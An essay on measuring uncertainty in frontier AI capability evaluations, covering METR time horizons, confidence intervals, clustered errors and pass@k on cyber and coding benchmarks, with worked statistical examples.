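Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. In cybersecurity, Google leaves some room for error by setting an alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary. An early alert is useful when tests are noisy, because a model that scores slightly too low by chance can still trigger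 it. The protection depends on whether the gap between the two levels is larger than the error in the score, so a result like Gemini 3.1 Pro's needs figures for both the gap and the error.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR publishes the best-known independent measurements of frontier models and has explained their uncertainty in more detail than any developer has. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model would succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AISI adapted its cyber time horizon from METR's.

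For each task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts every task several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) gave the typical number of runs as eight, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page on the method, describes six. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

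Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve predicts 80% success at tasks of about 1.2 hours and 20% at tasks of 120 hours. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope. If β were 1 and h were still 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

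METR's suite contains families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs would only refine the estimate for the tasks with mixed results, so the uncertainty in METR's estimates comes mostly from its choice of tasks, as it did for o1 on Cybench.

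### Why the interval widens when tasks run out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap similar to AISI's, but redraws whole task families before tasks and runs. The intervals have typically extended from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. In January, METR (2026) warned that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

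The interval became much wider for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of the interval.

Short tasks can't narrow such an interval. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 10-hour horizon should succeed at about 95% of five-minute tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon at about 98%. To tell the two models apart, METR needs tasks that they often fail, but few of its tasks were hard enough. The fitted curve crosses 50% at several hours in bootstrap samples that include those few tasks repeatedly, but far beyond the longest task in samples that include hardly any of them.

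To keep up with more capable models, METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals. But its February progress report (METR, 2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." More developers could do the same. A plain statement of where a test stops being reliable is often more useful than a very wide error bar, which readers tend to overlook in favour of the central estimate.

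In November METR published a new set of measurements that included much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) devoted a section of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to robustness checks and included appendices on task difficulty and time-horizon diagnostics. They also tested work that software can't grade, and those results would not show up in a time horizon, however narrow its interval. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

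### Errors outside METR's interval

A bootstrap interval assumes that the human times and the shape of the curve are correct. In March, METR estimated how much these assumptions matter for recent models. It had already fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had inflated these models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter.

| Source of error | Likely effect of a correction or alternative | In METR's interval? |
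|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower; 80% horizon up to 100% higher | No |
| Noise in human times | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower (0 to 60%); 80% horizon perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) | No |

Better results can sometimes lower a model's 50% horizon. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success at very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail easy ones. Each failure flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few tasks can also have a large influence on the horizon. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed a handful of optimisation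 problems on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

METR correctly concluded that reasonable choices mostly give results within its intervals. For Opus 4.6 this is a weak test, because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and almost any result would fit. Most of the corrections also lower the 50% horizon, so they don't average out as chance errors would.

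Outside researchers have repeated parts of this work using the data and code that METR publishes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 29% of the human times were values supplied by experts instead of valid measurements. They also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects how to read the older part of the trend, since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

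*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction for noise lowered them, so it isn't clear which way the human times bias the results overall. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic chart. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have caused such an error by recruiting stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but the author could not test for this.

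The interval applies only to tasks like those in METR's suite. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, he finds the METR-style figures 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because Naam reconstructed the METR-style figures from a different index, and the companies' internal tasks are messier than METR's. But even if he is off by a factor of five, the gap is larger than METR's usual error bar. For estimating how much of a company's research AI can do, the type of task therefore matters more than the width of the interval.

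### Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks and collects results from others. The index estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Nguyen and Fithian note that it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human time. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

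When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, it found acceleration on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. It noted that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, which limited its statistical power to detect a change. Reports often present "we found no difference" as if it meant "there is no difference", and a sentence like Epoch's is an easy way to prevent this. Epoch also warned that the three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

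Epoch AI is less careful when it passes on other people's numbers. Its *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's run count and describes the fitted curve, but it also describes a model's duration as reflecting "the longest task that the model can complete", which leaves out the success rate. GPT-5 could complete some tasks longer than its horizon and consistently failed at some shorter ones.

Epoch has also tested whether models that score high on its index do well at its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

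Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. When Astra launched in September, it scored 61.2 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Pooling many questions reduces chance error, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The order of the two models also depends on which benchmarks the company includes and how it weights them, and an error bar would not account for those choices.

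## The case for a confidence interval on every score

A test of 40 tasks can be seen as an experiment on a sample. The tester could have used other tasks of the same kind, and most readers care more about how the model performs on that kind of task than on those particular 40. On this view, a score without a confidence interval is incomplete, like an opinion poll without a margin of error.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, assumes that an evaluation's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates how well the model would do on that whole population. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains that one model may beat another only because of a lucky choice of questions.

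*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED describes this interval as the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions. That is slightly wrong, because the interval is meant to cover the model's true success rate. A second test would have its own chance error, so its score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

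Confidence intervals take little work to calculate, which is a large part of the case for reporting them. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that computes them from the table of results that testing software already produces. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or used benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

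### Where the variance comes from

Suppose a model attempts N tasks, with r runs at each. Every task has its own true success rate for that model, perhaps 90% for one and 20% for another. Two quantities then determine how much the score would vary:

- The between-task variance, B, measures how widely the true success rates differ from task to task.
- The within-task variance, W, measures how much the results of single runs at the same task differ. For a task with success rate p it is p × (1 − p), and W is the average over tasks.

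Miller shows that the two contributions add up:

variance of the score = B ÷ N + W ÷ (N × r)

The standard error is the square root of this. More runs reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both.

The 2024 joint report on o1 gives enough information to estimate B, the variance between challenges, and W, the variance between runs of the same challenge. Its success rate of 34.5% ± 7.1 on Cybench implies that B is about 0.20 and W is about 0.03. With 40 challenges and ten runs of each, B adds 0.20 ÷ 40, or 0.005, to the variance of the average score, and W adds 0.03 ÷ 400, or 0.000075.

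Miller advises against trying to remove W by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it give nearly the same answer every time. In one example, a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives whichever answer it previously gave more often, so every success rate becomes either 0 or 100%. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and extra runs can no longer reduce any of it. The score itself can also shift, as in another of Miller's examples, where it goes from 67% to 75%.

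### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether B ÷ N belongs in the error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the aim is generalized accuracy, on the wider set of tasks, both terms count. If it is benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed and the first term drops out:

variance for benchmark accuracy = W ÷ (N × r)

For o1 on Cybench, the standard error is about 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 7.1 points for generalized accuracy. The 95% intervals are roughly 33% to 36% and 21% to 48%, respectively. Both are correct, but a reader who sees "34.5%" with an unlabelled error bar can't tell which interval it shows.

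*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, starts from the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It covers 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication.

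In an invented example, two models take a 40-task test and get the same results on 34 tasks. Of the other six, model A always solves four that model B always fails, and B always solves two that A always fails. A wins by two tasks, or five percentage points, every time the test is repeated, so its accuracy on this benchmark is certainly higher. But a four-to-two split is weak evidence about the next 40 tasks, where B could easily win.

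NIST also checked the usual formula for the standard error and found that its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula includes uncertainty from sampling questions, which doesn't apply when the set of questions is fixed. An evaluator can therefore report a narrower interval if the claim is only about that fixed test.

For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On their data, it gave similar scores to plain averaging and narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions, mainly about the shape of that distribution, and an evaluator has to check these against the data.

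The method also separates variation between questions (B) from variation between runs of the same question (W). The models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin problems, the models' results were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied more from one question to another. On the fallacies, the reverse was true. Writing more questions would therefore best improve an estimate of generalized accuracy on the penguin problems, while extra runs would help more on the fallacies.

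NIST lets evaluators choose the measure and asks only that they state which one they used. ISED considers performance on similar questions usually more meaningful than accuracy on the benchmark itself. That seems right for most uses of frontier evaluations, since developers need to plan safeguards for more than the 40 challenges in Cybench. Benchmark accuracy is better when a developer wants to know whether an update has changed a model's behaviour on a fixed set of checks.

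### Small samples and perfect scores

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an interval from about 2% to 58% by this formula. Ten runs are not many, however, and there are better methods for counts of successes. The Wilson interval includes every success rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising, using a bell-curve approximation with the variance that rate implies. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses exact binomial probabilities instead.

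| Method | 3 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 83 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% | 76% to 90% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 89% to 100% | 74% to 89% |
| Exact | 7% to 65% | 88% to 100% | 74% to 90% |

ISED's example matches the Wilson interval. With 100 results, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by only a percentage point or two. With three successes in ten runs, the usual formula gives an interval that includes a success rate of 3%, yet a model with that rate would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 0.3% of the time.

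The usual formula for a confidence interval works worst on a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. CAISI reported 100.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME, but the exact interval for 30 out of 30 extends down to about 88%. CAISI probably ran the test seven times, and treating all 210 answers as independent would raise the lower end to 98%. But those answers cover only 30 problems, so 88% is the safer figure for performance on new ones. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the Zero Energy range, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on that range.

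Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each, then counted how often each type of confidence interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the usual formula contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

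Most of that shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. The simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes every possible count of successes equally likely. With 100 questions, 2 of the 101 possible counts give an interval of zero width, which lowers coverage by about two percentage points. With ten questions, 2 of the 11 possible counts do, so the usual intervals must miss the true success rate at least 18% of the time. Frontier models often score close to 0 or 100% on a test, so the problem is common in practice.

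Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. Resampling 30 successes always produces 30 successes, for example, so the interval has zero width. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which assumes before seeing the data that all success rates are equally likely and gives 11% to 61% for 3 successes in 10 attempts. They consider the exact interval too wide. For a decision about safeguards, though, an interval that is slightly too wide may be better than one that is too narrow.

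They concede that the usual formula is fine for large samples, but decline to say how many questions are enough. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to find the threshold. This argument is convincing for plain success rates. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, already recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either right or wrong.

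Small samples also affect which measure of uncertainty to report. Miller suggests giving the standard error in parentheses, whereas *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers confidence intervals. On a large test, a reader can calculate the 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score. This doesn't work for a score of 30 out of 30, because the correct interval lies entirely below the score. It is therefore safer to report an interval, along with the number of tasks and runs.

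### Results that are not independent

All the intervals in the table are calculated as if each result were a separate piece of evidence, but results often come in groups. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group, which is positive when both are above the average or both below it. If every group contains m results and any two results in a group have a correlation of ρ, this simplifies to:

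clustered error = ordinary error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The standard error stays the same when ρ, the correlation between results in the same group, is 0, but each group counts as a single result when ρ is 1. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

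Tasks in agent tests also come in groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes this for models that operate ordinary software, where tasks in the same application share menus and steps. It reports "under-coverage rates exceeding 50%" for intervals that ignore such correlations.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group, since they share its difficulty. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if each were a new question. The simple fix is to average the runs of each task first, as the American institute did for o1. Inspect does this by default.

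CAISI used Inspect for several of its tests of GLM-5.2, but its printed errors suggest that it pooled the answers. It does not state its method, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. The OTIS-AIME score alone can't settle the matter, but the other two mathematics tests are more informative. Their scores fit four runs at each problem:

| GLM-5.2's score | Fits | Error if pooled | Error if averaged by problem |
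|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME: 98.6 ± 0.8 | 207 of 210 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| PUMaC: 95.5 ± 1.4 | 210 of 220 | 1.4 | 1.3, or 1.5 to 2.7 |
| SMT: 97.8 ± 1.0 | 227 of 232 | 1.0 | 0.9, or 1.1 to 1.8 |

The lowest figure in the last column applies if every wrong answer was on a different problem, and the highest if the wrong answers were on as few problems as possible. On PUMaC, ten wrong answers on ten different problems give an error of 1.3. If only two of them share a problem, the error rises to 1.5. No arrangement gives the printed 1.4, but pooling the four runs does. The same is true of the 1.0 on SMT, and of the 96.4 ± 1.3 that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored on PUMaC. Some larger number of runs might reproduce these figures by coincidence, but pooling four runs explains all of them.

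The consequences are minor on the mathematics tests, since even the largest corrected error is under three points. They are probably more serious on ExploitBench because of how its flags are related. Lee and Brumley (2026), who created the test, describe an attack as a ladder of progressive capabilities. Epoch AI describes five tiers of flags, from reaching the vulnerable code to taking control of the program.

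Pooling explains the printed errors here too, including the 0.9 on GLM-5.2's score of 21.4%. The errors could come from per-flaw averages only if Mythos Preview, which captured 57.2% of the flags, had captured nearly the same number on almost every flaw.

Nobody outside CAISI can calculate the correct standard error without the results for each flaw, but the formula gives an idea of its size. If the 48 results for a flaw (three runs of 16 flags) were as strongly correlated as the translations in MGSM, the standard error would be about 3.5 points instead of 0.9. The 95% interval for performance on new flaws would be about 15% to 28%, rather than 20% to 23%.

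Clustered standard errors also have a problem with small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the intervals based on them were too narrow when there were few groups, and only a Bayesian model of the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK institute, offers hierarchical Bayesian models of this type as a further method for tests with very little data.

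### What the tasks are a sample of

Everything said so far about generalized accuracy depends on Miller's assumption that the tasks were drawn at random. In practice, people write tasks by hand, take them from competitions or use whatever is available. *Measuring what Matters* found that only 7.0% of the benchmark articles it reviewed used random sampling alone, which requires defining a set of possible tasks and drawing from it. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain.

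Statisticians have long objected to this kind of inference. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) discusses social scientists, who often generalize from whatever data they have to some larger population. According to the abstract of the 2012 edition, no amount of statistical technique gets far without an understanding of how the data arose, and "it is better to repeat the study" than to ask what would happen in principle if someone repeated it.

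For AI, the objection is that "95%" has no clear meaning for a hand-built test. Nobody can define the population that Cybench's 40 challenges came from, so nobody can check whether 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. A precise-looking interval may even do harm if readers think it accounts for all the ways real hacking differs from Cybench.

The best reply to the objection that test tasks aren't a random sample is that readers generalize from the score anyway. Someone who reads that a model solved 34.5% of a set of hacking challenges will conclude something about its hacking ability, with or without an interval. The interval shows how uncertain that conclusion would be if the tasks had been randomly sampled, and the real uncertainty is usually larger. It can be smaller when a tester deliberately covers every type of task in proportion, because the resulting set can be more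 representative than a random draw. That is a reason to explain how the tasks were chosen, but it doesn't justify omitting the interval.

A confidence interval is a weaker guide to performance on a wider set of tasks when those tasks differ systematically from the test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the later version. If the original set has 41 flaws, the exact interval for a perfect score extends down only to 91%, so the later flaws were evidently not like a fresh sample from the same population.

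Cyber ranges are a more extreme case. All ten runs at The Last Ones attempt the same task, so N is 1 and the data contain no information about B. Mythos Preview had three successes in ten runs, and the Wilson interval of 11% to 60% is a sound estimate of its benchmark accuracy on that one network. AISI would need to build more ranges to estimate accuracy on other networks, and an interval from The Last Ones alone should be labelled as applying only to that range.

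Testers can sometimes follow Berk and Freedman's advice literally. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested the model on its private PortBench tasks, which no developer could have trained on, and it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

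## The case for counting one success in several attempts

Even with a confidence interval, a success rate may be the wrong measure. In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview first finished the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. A 30% success rate would be too low for a company to rely on, but an attacker who can start again after each failure needs only one success. These results suggest a 71% chance of at least one success within three attempts.

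That 71% is the model's pass@3 on the range. The case for pass@k is that it matches the risk when a failed attempt has little consequence and success is easy to recognise.

### From writing code to breaking into computers

The measure comes from tests of programming. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues had a model write k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. In 2021 Chen, Tworek and colleagues improved the method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, using 164 hand-written problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

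The 100 programs are useful only to someone who can tell which of them works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked its best attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems on this measure. When the researchers instead submitted the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, without checking the answers first, the score was 33 points lower, at 44.5%.

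An attacker can often tell without extra work whether a hacking attempt succeeded, because they either get in or don't, and they can retry until something works. US AISI and UK AISI used pass@10 on o1 for this reason. On some tasks with easily checked answers, they also let the agent continue after a wrong answer until it found the right one or ran out of time.

How much retrying helps depends on how many tasks have mixed results, meaning the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint exercise by government institutes, found that one model had mixed results on 49% of 79 hacking tasks and a second model on 57%. It suggested using pass@k in future exercises. By contrast, in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming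 problems, and on average about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. They used a lower temperature than is usual for pass@k, which probably made the results more consistent.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Suppose a model succeeds in c of n runs at a task. To estimate pass@k, imagine picking k different runs from the n at random and asking how often the selection contains a success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

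pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, 35 of which contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%.

Chen and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. Any three of ten independent runs are also independent of each other, so the chance that a given selection contains only failures equals the true probability that three runs all fail. Averaging over all the selections doesn't change that.

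Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. With an observed rate of 30% and three attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, which would be right if the true success rate were exactly 30%. But 30% is only an estimate. Pass@k rises steeply when p is low and levels off when p is high, so an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

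If a model solves a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. A tester who makes two runs will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which average 62.5% when weighted by how often each occurs. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

The formula needs at least k runs, and with exactly k its estimate is very noisy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an exact expression for the standard error on a single task. For a task that a model solves 30% of the time, the standard error of pass@3 is 47 percentage points with three runs and 22 with ten. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times as many runs as k. By that standard, the ten runs in the o1 report were enough for pass@5 at most, and pass@10 needed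 at least 20.

### What a single value hides

The o1 report lists the model's success rate at each of Cybench's 40 challenges. It solved 13 every time and 22 never. It solved the other five in 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of the ten runs. Those counts are enough to calculate pass@k for any k up to ten:

| k | o1's pass@k on Cybench |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% |
| 2 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 42.0% |
| 10 | 45.0% |

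The first figure is a percentage point above the 34.5% the institutes printed, so either the list or the average probably contains a small mistake.

Pass@k never falls as k grows, so scores at different values of k are not comparable. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 5.5 led Muse Wonder by 67.1% to 66.1% at pass@1. Comparing Claude Opus 5.5's pass@4 of 79.2% with Muse Wonder's pass@1 would make that one-point lead look like 13 points. Labels can cause the same confusion. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 31.71% on "Pass@3 (Avg.)" and 43.90% on "Pass@3 (Max)". The first is the ordinary success rate over three runs, while most reports use "pass@3" to mean the second. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators document how they combine attempts, because the choice changes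 what they are measuring.

The best settings also depend on k, the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A tester who calculates both success rates from the same runs may understate one of them.

When pass@k is calculated from exactly k runs, each task is scored as either solved or unsolved, so one success in ten runs counts as much as ten. On three apprentice-level operating system tasks, o1 and the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same pass@10, but o1 succeeded in 60% of its runs and Sonnet in 13%.

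A challenge can also count as solved by luck. O1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges, two of them in only one of ten runs. If its true success rate on such a challenge is 10%, ten new runs would all fail about 35% of the time. The institutes' standard error of 8.0 points mostly reflects differences between challenges, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if someone repeated the ten runs on the same 40. If o1's observed success rates are its true ones, repeating the runs would typically change the score by about two points. The change would be larger if o1 has a small chance of solving some of the 22 unsolved challenges.

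### Choosing k and counting the cost

Ten attempts is an arbitrary number for hacking tasks. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this and wrote that choosing the number more systematically, with costs in mind, could represent real threats more accurately. A tester can largely avoid the problem by publishing the number of successes on each task, or the whole curve over k, the number of attempts, so that readers can choose the k that fits the attacker they have in mind.

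Even the whole curve ends at n attempts, and a determined attacker may make more. A model with a 1% success rate at a task will fail ten times in a row 90% of the time, yet it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts would fail.

Attempts also differ in price. Suppose one model costs $2 a run and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $50 a run and succeeds 80% of the time. The second has the higher pass@k at every k, but it costs $62.50 per success on average, compared with $20 for the first. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, alongside the success rate. This measure works best for one task at a time, since a figure pooled over many tasks can be low only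 because of the easy ones.

Another answer is to plot the chance of success against money spent instead of k, using the actual cost of each run. In the joint exercise, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so counting attempts understates the cost of retrying a hard task. Stopping at the first success saves the attacker some money. With a 30% success rate and a limit of three attempts, the attacker makes 2.2 attempts on average. The attacker could also spend the money on longer attempts instead of more attempts, since AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that larger token budgets raise success rates too.

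### Lucky guesses and failures that someone notices

Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because someone guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. For one set of biology questions, the American institute scored the most frequent of 20 answers, so an occasional lucky guess earned no credit. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed the multiple-choice questions from a mathematics test before calculating pass@k.

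Tasks with short numerical answers have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, on which a fairly weak model reached 100% when allowed 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. On Cybench, o1 solves 40% of tasks at least 20% of the time and 32.5% of tasks at least 80% of the time. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. At k = 10, 89% of the weight falls on thresholds below 20%, so pass@10 mostly measures whether a model can solve a task at all.

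This objection is weak for capture the flag challenges, because the flag is usually a long random string that nobody could guess. A rare success on these tasks is evidence of a real ability, so it makes sense to count it.

A more serious problem for cyber tests is that failed attempts can have consequences. Pass@k assumes that the tenth attempt has the same chance as the first, but a real defender may notice a failed attack and block the next one. The Last Ones range has no active defenders, so a pass@k measured on it describes an unopposed attacker. Retries can also do damage in ordinary work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) records cases in which an agent repeated an action and it took effect twice, which for a payment would mean paying the bill twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic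 bound on performance and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, as a pessimistic bound.

Attackers can partly avoid the consequences of failure by moving to another target. Irregular considers such an attacker, who can try many systems and needs only an occasional success. Pass@k may understate the danger in this case, because it repeats attempts at tasks the model can't do. On Cybench, o1's pass@3 is 39.6%, but its results imply that one attempt at each of three different challenges, chosen at random, would produce at least one flag about 74% of the time. Pass@k therefore fits an attacker who wants to break into one particular system and can fail there unnoticed.

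### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k. It argues that the measure is noisy, especially when k is close to the number of runs, n, and that it produces unstable rankings. The proposed method estimates the success rate on each task, initially assuming that all rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate is (c + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so 3 successes in 10 runs give 33%. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the initial assumption is right.

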